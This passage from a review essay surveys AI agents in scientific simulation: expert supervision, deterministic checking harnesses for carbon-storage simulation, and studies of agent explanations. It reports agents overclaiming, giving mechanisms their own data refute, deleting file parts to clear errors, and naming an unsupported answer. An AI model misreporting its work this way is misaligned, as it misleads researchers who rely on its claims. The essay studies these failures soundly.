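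Closer supervision was not always better. When building a graphical interface for a flood-prediction tool, the developers gave the agent only as much work at each step as they could comfortably review. They think this was probably slower and more expensive than necessary. Across several projects, they got better results when they defined the task clearly at a higher level and left the agent room to plan. An expert working this way spends less time reading individual edits and more time on the design beforehand and the tests afterwards.

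Schwartz found the opposite, that Claude lost direction unless he kept the steps small. SINTEF did part of its work with a newer model, which may explain some of the difference, but its software tasks also had better tests. SINTEF's evidence consists of its own accounts of its projects, and it did not time anyone doing the same jobs by hand. Still, the evidence fits the physics cases, where experts could supervise less if a reference existed but had to supervise closely if the only test was whether the result looked right to them.

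### Does the supervisor have to be able to do the work?

Schwartz caught Claude's errors because he had spent decades doing similar calculations. The astrophysicist Minas Karamanis concludes in his essay *The machines are fine. I'm worried about us* (ergosphere blog, 2026) that "the supervision is the physics". A beginner with the same agent would have produced a wrong paper without knowing it. If Karamanis is right, supervised agents make experts faster but do little about the shortage of experts, which was the main reason for delegating the whole pipeline.

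The gluon result is a partial answer, because the researchers who had failed to find the formula were still fully able to check it. A supervisor therefore needs to be able to recognise a correct answer, which can be much easier than producing one. This still takes expertise, because someone has to know that the recursion exists and that satisfying it shows the formula is correct. Without such a test, checking an answer properly comes close to working it out again.

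Karamanis argues that stronger models will widen the range of problems an agent can attempt, but that someone will still have to know what a right answer looks like. This is a reply to a view that many people hold, and that Karamanis has heard since 2023, that better models will remove the difficulty.

The models have improved much since then. In September 2026, a commercially available Claude model computed an amplitude that researchers in von Hippel's old field had set as a challenge to AI. 4 gravitons' *It Got to My Field* (2026) reports that this cost about $1,000 and took little guidance, but adds that the problem had a clear recipe and was especially easy to verify. In November, Anthropic's *Claude solves two open problems in the physics of black holes* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had solved two open problems related to quantum gravity. Kagan-Kans's *I spoke to seven physics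 experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026) describes a benchmark of unpublished problems, each about a day's work for a leading physicist, of which GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90%.

These results are well beyond the second-year-student level of December 2025, and errors on every page are no longer to be expected. But the benchmark's organisers could count the failures only because the physicists who contributed the problems had already solved them. A physicist who gave an agent a hundred new problems of the same kind might get back ten or more wrong answers, with nothing to distinguish them from the correct ones. Supervisors also find it harder to keep checking for errors as they become rarer.

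Schwartz's own role has also changed. *Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026), a follow-up essay, describes looking for problems that suit language models instead of pushing them through problems that suit people. Claude found that similar calculations turn up in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. Many of these connections were correct but of little interest at first, so Schwartz brought in specialists from those fields to steer the work towards questions they cared about. The work still needed experts, but more to choose the questions than to catch mistakes.

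### Where the next supervisors will come from

Schwartz's estimate of one to two years with a student leaves out the training the student gets in that time. A student who completes such a project has learned to do the next one, and in ten years may be supervising others. Schwartz acknowledges that running fits and debugging plots is one of the main ways students learn, and calls handing this work to Claude a welcome relief. In nanoscale's *AI and the practice of theoretical physics* (2026), a reply to the essay, the physicist Douglas Natelson objects that university research exists to educate people as well as to answer questions.

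Karamanis illustrates the loss with two imaginary doctoral students. Alice spends a year reading papers, writing code that fails and finding out why. Bob has an agent summarise the papers, fix the code and write the text. Both publish one decent paper, and their supervisor cannot tell their years apart, but without the agent Bob is still a beginner. Karamanis argues that nobody can separate the tedious work from the instructive work in advance, because nobody knows which debugging will turn out to matter. The story describes how the loss could happen but does not measure how often it does.

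Von Hippel thinks this concern applies to agents, even though people raised it about calculators too and physicists have managed without computing logarithms by hand. The difference, on this view, is that programming a calculation teaches much the same discipline as doing it on paper. In both cases, a person has to specify exactly what they mean and then sees what follows from it. Checking an agent's work also requires that discipline, but prompting is a poor way to learn it because the same instruction can lead to different results.

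Experienced researchers may also be at risk. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett warned that scientists who rely on AI tools may come to believe they understand more than they do, and that science could end up producing more while understanding less. A supervisor who overestimated their own understanding would be a poor safeguard without realising it. Møyner and colleagues see the same danger for organisations, which may lose the people who could tell when the agent is wrong if they delegate too much judgement too early.

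Von Hippel doubts that professors will replace their students with agents. In theoretical physics, he says, a professor often takes on a student project for the student's sake, so an easier way to get the result doesn't remove the reason for the project. He worries more about students who use agents to skip the work. Karamanis's colleagues learned to do the work before they took up agents. To help avoid the problem, a department could require the same order by having students complete at least one project by hand. It would have to keep this rule even though the job market rewards the number of papers.

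Schwartz answers that the need for supervisors may not last. He expects language models to reach the level of a finished PhD or a postdoctoral researcher by about March 2027. At a physics conference in March 2026, he predicted that they would surpass human intelligence within five years (Chua, 2026, *Is ‘vibe physics’ the future?*). Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, speaking in a personal capacity, disagreed and said that asking good questions was still entirely a human skill, though he thought AI might acquire it within a decade.

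The progress since March makes Schwartz's forecast look less extravagant, but a university that acts on it risks more than one that doesn't. If a department keeps teaching students to calculate and the forecast proves right, it will have lost some speed and a few papers. But training a physicist takes most of a decade, so a department that stops will not have trained the people it needs in the 2030s to spot a wrong factorization formula if the forecast proves wrong.

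## The case for enclosing the agent in fixed checking code

Supervision depends on an expert who keeps paying attention and on people who can eventually replace that expert. Supporters of the third view want to depend less on both. They have experts write their checks once as deterministic code, and accept only the results that pass. The language model's error rate then matters less, because the surrounding code should stop the wrong results.

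Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi (2026), in *Reliability by Architecture*, describe a harness of this kind that they built at Stanford University to simulate underground carbon dioxide storage. Operators inject the gas into porous rock full of salt water, beneath a layer of dense rock, called the caprock, that keeps it from escaping. The simulator, the open-source program GEOS, computes how fluids move through the rock, how the rock deforms and how faults respond.

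GEOS reads its instructions from an input file with a strict format. The version in the study recognises about 275 kinds of element and nearly 3,000 attributes. These change between releases, so a language model can easily write a file that looks right but uses obsolete syntax.

### How the harness divides the work

Taverniers and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, for the tasks that need interpretation and deterministic code for whatever they could express as a rule.

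| Step | Language model | Deterministic code |
|---|---|---|
| Read the request | Extracts the geometry, fluids, well controls and duration | Finds similar example files and the current documentation |
| Build the input file | Chooses how to make the mesh and writes the parts that no rule covers | Sizes the mesh, converts units, assigns materials to regions and builds the parts that rules cover |
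| Set the starting state | Extracts the requested values | Calculates initial pressures and well controls |
| Repair a failed run | Diagnoses the error and proposes an edit | Tries known corrections first, checks each proposed edit and counts the attempts |
| Judge the result | May write a summary | Applies the checks and decides whether to accept |

The code corrects the structure of the language model's draft, for example by adding a missing declaration or fixing a reference to a region that the mesh does not contain. It also calculates quantities that depend on others, such as underground pressure, which rises with depth because of the weight of the salt water. A language model may simply write down a plausible figure for this pressure, so the code calculates it from the density in the chosen fluid model, then sets the pressure in each well relative to it.

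Before GEOS runs, the code checks that the file has a valid structure, that its values are physically possible and that they match the request. After the run, it applies physics checks, such as whether the increase in stored carbon dioxide equals the amount injected, and fidelity checks on the saved results. The harness accepts a simulation only if the run finished and every applicable check passed. A warning or missing data prevents acceptance.

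Taverniers and colleagues define reliability as withholding acceptance when a check fails or evidence is missing. A harness that rejected everything would meet that definition, so they also counted how many attempts the harness accepted.

### Eighty attempts at two problems

The main experiment used two problems, each covering a year. In one, a plume of carbon dioxide already in the rock rises. In the other, one well injects carbon dioxide and another takes fluid out. The researchers tested four versions of the harness, adding one component at a time, and gave each version ten attempts at each problem.

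| Version of the harness | Structurally valid inputs | Accepted simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Adding documentation and examples | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Adding code that corrects the structure | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Adding code that calculates initial states and well controls | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Documentation and examples solved the syntax problem, but none of the attempts produced an acceptable simulation. Even after the structural corrections, all ten plume attempts had the wrong initial pressure and temperature. Nine of the ten two-well attempts broke the requested relationship between well pressure and rock pressure, and the tenth failed a pressure-limit check before the run.

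The structural corrections help, but this table doesn't show it because of the order in which the researchers added the components. In a separate test on 20 saved files, with the calculation of initial states and well controls switched on, the harness accepted 9 files without the structural corrections and all 20 with them.

The researchers had developed their rules on these same two problems, so the perfect score shows only that rules work where someone has already written them. The zeros understate what the language model can do, because repair was switched off for this experiment. The model got no feedback from running its file in GEOS and could not try again.

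### A general coding agent with a good tutorial

In *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?*, Shi and Zhang (2026) tested ordinary coding agents on a range of engineering simulations and let them try again. The simulations included 110 fluid-flow cases from FoamBench, a benchmark that compares the computed fields with a reference solution. Claude Opus 4.6 in a general-purpose coding harness solved 96.4% of these cases, compared with a published 88.2% for a specialised team of agents. When it could call the simulation tools only twice per case, enough to build a mesh and run the solver once, it solved 71.8%.

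Making the agent read a relevant tutorial first added 15.5 percentage points, while telling it to reflect on its own work added nothing. Shi and Zhang conclude that engineers should spend their effort on supplying domain knowledge instead of building specialised machinery.

They acknowledge that each figure comes from a single run and that the specialised systems had used the models available at the time. The FoamBench cases are also adapted from the simulator's official tutorials, so their answers are close to existing examples. On FEABench, which requires a numerical answer within 10% of the target value, the best agents solved only 5 of 15 cases.

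These results are a stronger argument against elaborate teams of agents than against fixed checks. FoamBench itself uses fixed code to compare each answer with a reference solution, and Shi and Zhang found gaps of roughly 20 points between scoring simulations by whether they ran and scoring them by their computed fields. An engineer with a new problem has no reference solution, so even a better agent would need some other check.

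### The wrong amount of carbon dioxide, correctly balanced

A failure during the development of the Stanford harness shows what such a check must do. The request was to inject 2 kg of carbon dioxide per second for 1,460 days, then stop and monitor the site until day 3,650. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the total should be

2 × 86,400 × 1,460 = 252,288,000 kg

or about 252 million kg. The language model instead wrote input files that injected 5 or 10 kg per second and did not stop. At 5 kg per second, the simulation would have injected 631 million kg by day 1,460 and, if it continued to the end, 1.58 billion kg by day 3,650, more than six times the requested amount.

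The mass-balance check passed. It compares the increase in stored carbon dioxide with the amount injected, and both figures come from the same run. If nothing leaks, injecting 1.58 billion kg adds 1.58 billion kg to the store. Mass is conserved at any injection rate, so the check cannot show whether the simulation used the rate the user wanted. Adding more physics checks would not help, just as it did not with the cantilever.

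The harness now has fidelity checks for this, in which code reads the rate and stopping time from the input file and compares them with the requested values. The code also checks that the store has gained 252,288,000 kg, to within 1%, when injection stops, and that the amount then stays nearly constant. In five new runs in which code built the injection schedule, the largest error when injection stopped was less than one part in a million.

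Fidelity checks on the input cannot replace physics checks either, because the solver can lose mass during the run even when the input file has the right rate and duration.

### Two defects that passed

Taverniers and colleagues also tested how much the physics checks catch on their own. They took a valid input for a problem that couples fluid flow to rock deformation, switched off the usual pre-run checks, and introduced seven defects one at a time. Four made GEOS stop at the start. The run with a porosity of 1.8, which is impossible because pores can't take up more space than the rock that contains them, finished but failed a physics check. The runs with the other two defects finished and passed the physics checks.

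One of these was a negative density for the solid rock. The physics checks missed it because they read the density of the fluid, but the full harness rejects it before the run. The other gave the caprock the same permeability as the storage rock, so it was no longer a seal. That permeability is a possible value, and the output matched the correct model's over the simulated period. Only comparing each layer with the request would reveal the mistake.

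The caprock defect is more worrying because a storage site depends on its seal. The harness's general permeability check passes if at least one value in the file is within a factor of 12 of the requested one. It is meant to catch unit errors and does not confirm that every layer has the right value. The researchers checked layers and materials in the two flow problems, but they had to define those checks specifically for those problems.

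Numerical settings can cause similar trouble. In another test, the researchers increased the first time step from about 17 minutes to 11.6 days and switched off a feature that helps the solver converge. The run finished and passed all its physics checks, but its results differed from the original run's by up to 8.57%, well above the 1% the researchers allowed. They could detect this error only because they had the original run for comparison.

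*Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) automates part of the fidelity check for MOOSE, another simulator of coupled physical processes. Many objects in a MOOSE input file stand for a known term in an equation, so fixed code can reconstruct the equations and compare them with the intended ones. When three language models repaired their files using only error messages, 39–40% of each model's 220 cases ran but solved the wrong physics. The share fell to 28–31% when the models received a list of the mismatches instead.

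The method is weak at detecting numerical errors. About an eighth of the flawed first drafts had errors only in coefficients or material properties, and those drafts still scored 0.94 out of 1 on average. In ordinary use, a language model also infers the "intended" equations from the request. If it misreads the request, the comparison can still pass, just as a hand calculation for the cantilever can confirm a misunderstanding.

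### Repairs that change as little as possible

During development, the Stanford harness once had the language model rewrite a whole input file to remove some warnings. The new file no longer contained the event that told the solver to run, so GEOS exited without taking a single time step. Song and colleagues similarly observed that a model may delete a term that refers to something undefined, which removes the error but can turn a time-dependent problem into a time-independent one.

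The harness therefore limits what a repair may change. If no known correction applies, the language model receives the request, the file and the error message. When repairing a file the user supplied, the model must name the exact attribute or element to change, and it may delete an element only if nothing else refers to it. Code applies the edit to a copy and checks that the copy is valid and still contains everything it needs. If the edit fails, the original is unchanged. The harness does not retry a failed edit, and it passes the problem to a person after at most 20 attempts. The model may revise more of a file at once if it wrote the file itself.

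The researchers tested this on two valid files and three copies with planted defects: a broken reference to a well control, a missing table of rock properties and a broken reference to a solver. All three defects stopped the run. With repair switched on, each defect took one edit to fix, and the valid files stayed unchanged. For the broken solver reference, the repaired simulation reproduced the original in all 495 comparisons of pressure, stress and displacement.

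All three errors were easy to detect, and the researchers chose them because the harness could already repair them. Limiting repairs also doesn't prevent every bad one, since adding the extra support to the cantilever would have been a very small edit.

### The cost of writing rules

The main objection to this approach is that someone has to write rules for each new kind of problem. Before the Stanford researchers could demonstrate their harness on a harder case, with three faults that could slip, they had to write procedures for the initial stresses, the friction and the flow of fluid along the faults. The harness then went from a written description to an accepted simulation in 10.9 minutes without human help. No fault slipped or opened in that run, so it did not test those behaviours. Taverniers and colleagues say their results don't show that the harness can handle unfamiliar problems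 by itself.

They reply that much of the work is reusable. The same library of physics checks served all their GEOS problems, and when they could express a correction as a rule, they added it to the code. The approach also helped with a heat-transfer problem in OpenFOAM, a fluid-flow simulator. The problem needs 56 consistent input files. Given a complete working example, the language model wrote only about 43 of them, and none of its five attempts ran, whereas all five ran when code supplied the missing files.

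Coding agents can also help to write the rules. Claude Code and Codex assisted with the Stanford correction routines and checks, under the lead author's direction and review. This saves work, but a mistake in a rule affects every simulation that uses it, so the checking code needs its own verification. People can test rules before using them. The Stanford physics checks, for example, caught all 15 violations that the researchers fed directly to them. But when the researchers reran a published storage benchmark, only one of the seven carbon dioxide totals that their scripts extracted was close to the official result, with a difference of up to 1.6%. The other six had errors of 50% to 168%.

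The researchers also tried adding a language model to review requirements that no rule covered. It found all 12 planted contradictions but approved only one of 12 valid inputs, so they left it out of the main experiments.

A thinner layer of code takes less effort to build but achieves less. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also used GEOS. It gave an ordinary coding agent a short reference sheet and a tool for checking the input file's structure, and in some versions did not let the agent finish until the structure was valid. On an easy problem, the agent took about five minutes to write input files as good as those a geoscientist new to GEOS produced in three hours.

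On ten harder problems, the checking code raised the average similarity to an expert's files from 0.72 to as much as 0.79, mostly because the agent no longer submitted empty or unreadable files. Wrong values remained about as common. They were the main fault in 12 of 51 runs without the checking code and in 9 to 15 with different versions of it. This fits the Stanford result, where every simulation could be unacceptable even when all the files were valid.

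### Where agents for atomistic simulation draw the line

Materials scientists who simulate the motion of atoms face the same choice. Somasundaram, Habib and colleagues (2026) report in *An Agentic Orchestration of Atomistic Simulations* that AtomAgents, an early system, ran only simulation scripts that people had written. Their own agent at Los Alamos writes its scripts freely. When asked for the melting temperature of aluminium, it got 868 K, while an established toolkit gave 934 K for the same model of the atoms. The user had to know that 868 K was wrong and describe the standard method, which simulates solid and liquid side by side. The agent then got 947–950 K, which agrees with the toolkit within its margin of error.

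Expert-written tools prevent some of these mistakes but take a lot of work to write. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing AtomisticSkills for Agentic Atomistic Research*, assembled a library of more than 100 procedures and 50 tools for coding agents. When they compared it with 500 published papers in computational materials science, it covered an average of 56% of the procedures in each paper, and all of the procedures in only about 15% of the papers.

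In *El Agente Gráfico*, code determines which calculations may follow the current one, and the language model chooses among them. Bai, Aldossary and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5 averaged 98.9% on six university-level chemistry exercises with this system. Under a stricter definition of success, the chance of three successful runs in a row was only 54%. The agent's choices can still vary even though the restrictions make its path predictable.

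Paimon, a system from Seoul National University, takes the opposite approach. Its agents write scripts from the software's documentation and plain-language procedures, and other language models review the scripts. In *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations*, Park, Chung and colleagues (2026) say that this lets Paimon run simulations for which nobody has built a tool. But 4 of 30 complete runs ended in silent errors, and the team concludes that such agents would benefit from deterministic mechanisms.

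### What the request leaves out

A fidelity check needs a stated requirement to compare with, and people rarely state everything. If the Stanford harness detects a gap, it either uses a default and records it or asks for clarification. But the record omits values that the language model filled in, because the input file doesn't show where a value came from. JutulGPT also logs its assumptions, but Lie, Møyner and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Scientific Simulation* that the log omits defaults the simulator applies silently.

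Agents may not ask for missing information even when they can. Ho and colleagues removed values from their task descriptions and let the agent consult a supervisor, another language model that had the full description. The agent consulted it in 2 of 64 trials. It mostly copied the missing values from example files for similar problems, which may be sensible for a solver setting but is risky for the permeability of a particular rock.

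Taverniers and colleagues propose recording the origin of every value, so that a reviewer can see which came from the request and which were defaults or a model's guesses. They have not built this yet. It would shorten the expert's work considerably by letting them go straight to the doubtful values.

Fixed checking code does not show whether the request itself was sensible. It can confirm that a simulation injected 2 kg per second for four years, but not that this is the right rate to study or that the geological model includes the fault that matters. The researchers leave these judgements to experts, who must make them before drawing any scientific conclusion. A regulator who wants to know whether a caprock will hold for centuries could learn very little from a one-year simulation, even if it passed every check.

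## The case against trusting agents with scientific claims

Checking code can confirm that a simulation is the one the user requested, but someone still has to explain what the result means. Supporters of the fourth view want people to keep doing this, because others will use the explanation to predict what happens in conditions nobody has simulated.

Two position papers argue against trusting agents with scientific claims. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, argue that language models are poor at discovery because of how developers train them. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, reports an experiment in which agents reached results that looked right but explained them with wrong physics.

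### What the training data leave out

Bisht and colleagues limit their argument to the natural sciences. They don't dispute that agents can work autonomously in mathematics, where a proof checker can show an agent within seconds that it is wrong. But a chemist may need months to find out whether a new material can be made, and then has to interpret the result. An agent with so little feedback depends heavily on what it learned in training.

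Journals mostly publish successes. Failed syntheses and abandoned candidates rarely reach the literature, and neither do the unwritten tricks that laboratories rely on, so language models learn little about them. Training on more papers of the same kind would not help. Bisht and colleagues cite evidence from two chemistry studies that the omission matters. In 2016, a machine-learning model trained on unpublished failed syntheses chose conditions for making new crystals better than experienced chemists did. In the other study, researchers skewed a training set toward successes to match the published literature, and the correlation between predicted and actual results fell from 0.78 to 0.49.

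Both studies used models that predict chemical reactions. Neither tested Bisht and colleagues' inference that an agent exposed to more failures would be better at abandoning a wrong hypothesis. The inference is plausible, but weaker for simulation than for the laboratory, because an agent can easily produce failed simulations and developers can train on them, as Bisht and colleagues recommend.

### Twelve models with similar ideas

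Developers train language models on which answers people prefer. Bisht and colleagues argue that people tend to prefer familiar answers, so this training pulls a model towards the consensus. They worry, for example, that agents asked for new battery electrolytes will keep proposing the two or three families that dominate the literature.

To see how much models differ, researchers gave 12 models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI 102 papers in materials science and biology, and had each model write ten new hypotheses per paper. They converted each hypothesis into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared the lists, with 1 for a perfect match. On the materials papers, two hypotheses about the same paper scored 0.72 on average when they came from the same model and 0.64 when they came from different companies' models. Hypotheses about different papers scored 0.39.

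Ten hypotheses from one model contained an estimated 2.9 distinct ideas, compared with 3.6 when each hypothesis came from a different model. A researcher who consults a second or third model for fresh ideas therefore gains little.

The experiment doesn't show why the models agree. They share much of their training text, and Bisht and colleagues did not test versions from before preference training or compare the models with people. Ten scientists who read the same paper and each wrote one sentence on what to test next might also agree a good deal. The researchers claim only that the result is consistent with their explanation.

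### The replies to more optimistic views

Bisht and colleagues dispute the expectation, held by many researchers, that larger models and better harnesses will solve these problems. They argue that a larger model trained in the same way would reach the same consensus more fluently. Their evidence on harnesses comes from *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), which analysed more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains. The language model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the choice of harness for 1.5%. Agents ignored evidence they had gathered in 68% of runs and revised a belief after a contrary result in only 26%.

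These numbers need some care because a language model labelled the reasoning steps and because the two papers share two authors, so the second is not independent support for the first. The agents also ignored evidence most often on routine workflows (82% of runs), where they succeeded most, so ignoring an intermediate result is not always a fault.

The 1.5% comes from comparing two ordinary harnesses, and more specialised ones may do better. *EvoSCM* (2026) describes a system that makes an agent keep an explicit causal model linking each hypothesis to the evidence for and against it. In three domains, the system's explanations were more accurate than those of the baseline agents. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) found that an agent with an ordinary planning harness spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating its beliefs. When a protocol required updates, the agent went through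 the full cycle. Agents may therefore fail to update their beliefs partly because the harness doesn't require it.

Other optimists cite AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and GNoME, which proposed 2.2 million crystal structures. Bisht and colleagues reply that people chose the problem and the measure of success in both cases, as they did for the agent systems that search for high scores. They also expect human oversight of a task to end only once someone has solved the specific problem that made people necessary, not simply because agents have improved.

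### Telling muons from electrons

Eulig, a physicist at Harvard, tested agents' explanations directly. The paper proposes judging three things separately. The outcome is whether the result is correct. The mechanism claim has to be correct in all the conditions the agent says it covers. Honesty means that the agent states its limits and changes its mind when the data contradict it. Eulig would give an agent the trust due to a scientific co-author only if it passed on all three, and otherwise would use it as a tool. (This concerns how far to rely on its claims, which is a different matter from journals' authorship rules.)

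The task comes from neutrino detectors, which use light sensors embedded in ice. A fast charged particle gives off a cone of faint light, called Cherenkov light, as it crosses the ice, and a sensor records when each photon arrives. Eulig asked whether the arrival times at one sensor can distinguish a muon from an electron. A muon travels straight for 100 metres or more, but only a short stretch of its track sends light directly at the sensor, so a group of photons arrives within a few nanoseconds (billionths of a second), followed by a few later ones. An electron sets off a compact shower of particles, whose light arrives over about 10 nanoseconds.

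A good measure therefore looks at the very start of each event. The early fraction is

early fraction = (photons that arrive within 1 ns of the first photon) ÷ (all photons in the event)

At a distance of 10 metres, it averages about 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons, and the gap is similar at 20 metres. At 25 metres only about four photons arrive per event, too few for a reliable answer from one small simulation. The obvious alternative, the standard deviation of the arrival times, is nearly the same for both particles at 10 metres and 2 to 4 nanoseconds larger for muons at 20 and 25 metres.

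The agents worked in Geant4, a widely used program for simulating particles. They could run up to six simulations of 50 events each. Eulig ran Claude Opus 4.6 five times with each of four prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro once with each prompt, for 28 episodes in all.

| Prompt | What it added to the question | Opus 4.6: generally valid measure | Opus 4.6: right answer, wrong mechanism | Gemini 2.5: right answer, wrong mechanism |
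|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Nothing | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Procedure | Five steps, including a section on what could be wrong | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| Definition | The early fraction and the physics behind it | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Misleading hints | Two measures to compute, with one partly true and one false claim about them | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |

The last two columns count episodes in which the agent's result holds up where the agent demonstrated it, but the explanation contradicts the agent's own data or is broader than the data support. This happened in 4 of the 20 Opus episodes and 3 of the 8 Gemini ones. In another episode, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed almost complete separation at 10 metres when its method did little better than chance. Eulig did not count this episode because an ordinary check of the result would have exposed the error.

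### A time window that stretches

The three open-ended agents that went wrong had noticed that early light matters, but they used the first 20–25% of each event's time range instead of a fixed 1-nanosecond window. This makes the measure depend on how many photons the event contains, although it looks like a reasonable way to put all events on the same scale.

At 10 metres, a typical electron event has 114 photons and a typical muon event has 14. Having more photons makes it more likely that one will arrive very late and stretch the range of arrival times. Suppose nearly all of an electron event's photons arrive within 20 nanoseconds but a straggler arrives after 200. The first quarter of the range lasts 50 nanoseconds and contains almost all the photons. If a muon event's last photon arrives after 40 nanoseconds, its first quarter lasts only 10 nanoseconds and contains a much smaller share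 of the photons. The electron event then appears to have more early light, even though the muon event has the sharper start.

In the agents' data, this stretching window gave 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons at 10 metres. At 25 metres, where both particles produce about four photons, it gave 0.51 for each. All three agents explained the difference at close range by saying that the electron's compact shower concentrates its light at the start. None of them compared this result with the fixed window, which shows muons well ahead in the same events.

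They did notice the separation fading and limited their claims to short distances, but they were wrong about why the measure worked there. Anyone who accepted their explanation, that compact showers were the cause, would expect a more sensitive sensor to make little difference. The real cause is the number of photons, so such a sensor could change the result completely.

The five-step procedure did not lead Opus to the right measure either. All five agents computed an early fraction, but four tried only windows of 5 nanoseconds or more, saw little separation and dropped it. Three settled on counting photons, which distinguishes the particles but ignores the arrival times Eulig had asked about. The zero in the table makes the procedure look more successful than it was, because these three agents offered no mechanism that could be marked wrong.

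When given the definition, all five Opus agents found the best window and warned that the measure was unreliable at 25 metres. The warnings were not spontaneous, because the prompt had asked for limitations and mentioned low photon counts as an example. Still, the improvement from 0 of 5 successes without the definition to 5 of 5 with it suggests that the agent could do the whole analysis once someone supplied the idea.

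### Episode 19

The prompt with misleading hints contained two claims. The first, that arrival times should be more spread out for muons, is true at 20 and 25 metres but hardly at 10. The second, that electrons should produce more early light, is false. All five Opus agents explicitly rejected the false claim after seeing their data, so they did well by the usual test of honesty.

The agent in episode 19 then chose the spread as its best measure. It explained that light from different points along a muon's track would arrive over 10–15 nanoseconds. By that explanation, the separation should be clearest at 10 metres, but in the agent's table the muon spread there was 6.73 nanoseconds, barely above the electrons' 6.52. The agent also dismissed the early fraction, saying that the order of the two particles wasn't stable, although its table showed a higher fraction for muons at all three distances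 (0.365 against 0.170, 0.365 against 0.200 and 0.363 against 0.338). It presented the spread as working in general, although its data showed a separation only at 20 and 25 metres.

Eulig also tested the explanation by removing the latest 5% of photons from each event. This cut the average muon spread at 10 metres from 7.2 to 2.6 nanoseconds. Most of the spread therefore comes from a few late photons, not from the length of the track.

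The agent's choice had some basis. At 25 metres, the spread is the steadier of the two measures, putting the particles in the wrong order in 5 of 26 small runs, compared with 11 of 26 for the early fraction. The agent had this evidence and could defensibly have claimed that the spread helps at longer distances. Instead, it made a broader claim and supported it with a mechanism that its own numbers refuted, shortly after it had used the same numbers to correct someone else's mistake.

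### The regime-shift check

Eulig proposes a check that uses the agent's explanation against itself. It asks what the explanation predicts in a neighbouring condition (a different "regime") and compares the prediction with a simulation. For episode 19, it works as follows:

1. Write down the mechanism. Muons have a wide spread because their light comes from many points along a long track.
2. Turn it into a prediction with a direction, for a condition the agent did not use to justify its measure. At 10 metres, the muon spread should clearly exceed the electron spread.
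3. Find the data, or run one more simulation. The agent's table already contains both values.
4. Compare. The values are 6.73 and 6.52 nanoseconds, so the prediction fails, and a person should review the claim before anyone accepts it.

The same steps work on a Gemini 2.5 Flash episode in which the agent claimed that electron events are more spread out at every distance. The claim was true at 10 metres (5.68 against 4.73 nanoseconds) but false at 20 metres (9.10 against 10.25 nanoseconds).

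The check requires few resources and relies on the simulator instead of another language model. But it can only reject explanations, not confirm them, because a wrong mechanism that happens to predict the right direction will pass. It also tests only the explanation, not the model. The cantilever with one support too many would pass because its deflection still grows with the cube of its length.

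One check caught four of the seven cases. Eulig caught the other three by recalculating the early fraction with the fixed window, which requires already knowing the right measure. Those three came from the open prompt, the one closest to real discovery, where nobody would know that measure in advance. Eulig also designed both checks after classifying the episodes, so their combined score of seven out of seven doesn't measure how often they would catch new errors.

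### How much weight 28 episodes can bear

Eulig claims only that this kind of failure exists, and the sample is too small to support much more. Four cases in 20 are consistent with a true rate of about 6% to 44%, and 0 of 5 successes in open-ended discovery is consistent with a success rate of up to about one half. But the difference between 0 of 5 and 5 of 5 is much harder to attribute to chance.

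The author alone classified all the episodes. Other researchers can recompute the numbers from the published simulation data, but they may disagree about what counts as an agent's explanation. In the three open-ended cases, the wrong mechanism belonged to a secondary measure, so a stricter reader might count only one of the 20 episodes, episode 19. Relying on a reviewer's judgment is a common weakness in the field. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of misattributed numbers in papers written by agents, notes that evidence of unreliable agent reports comes almost entirely from expert review or a single language model acting as judge.

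Eulig also used only one task, though it suits the purpose because it offers tempting measures that work at some distances and fail at others. Similar failures occur elsewhere. In one case, an agent defended a wrong reactor model. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examined science benchmark answers that had been marked correct and found that 8.2% to 44.1% of them, depending on the model, relied on an invalid shortcut such as guessing or trying out numbers. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) gave 100 research tasks to eight models and found 625 instances of overclaiming, which was among the most common faults. These studies measure different things, so their rates can't be combined with Eulig's, but they make it unlikely that the detector task is an isolated case.

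### Newer models

Anthropic and Google have replaced the models that Eulig tested, and there is good evidence that newer models explain better. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) put agents in 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws of motion. To pass, an agent had to predict how particles would move and explain the law. GPT-5.4 passed 0.9% of the worlds on a single attempt, and its successor GPT-5.5 passed 21.7%. GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions, but Claude Opus 4.7 gave slightly better explanations and passed more worlds. Wiemann and colleagues think GPT-5.5 tended to settle on a law early and then adjust that law's parameters.

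Tests from October 2026 suggest that the problem persists. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, gave agents 18 multiple-choice questions about which genes are active in individual cells. They also made altered copies of the data, either removing the evidence for the correct answer or reversing it to favour another option. An answer counted as grounded in the evidence if the agent got the original question right, changed or qualified its answer when the evidence was removed, and followed the evidence when it was reversed. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 98% of the original questions correctly, but only 35% of its answers were grounded. In one run, an agent noticed that the gene in question was missing from the data but named it anyway because it was the only option left.

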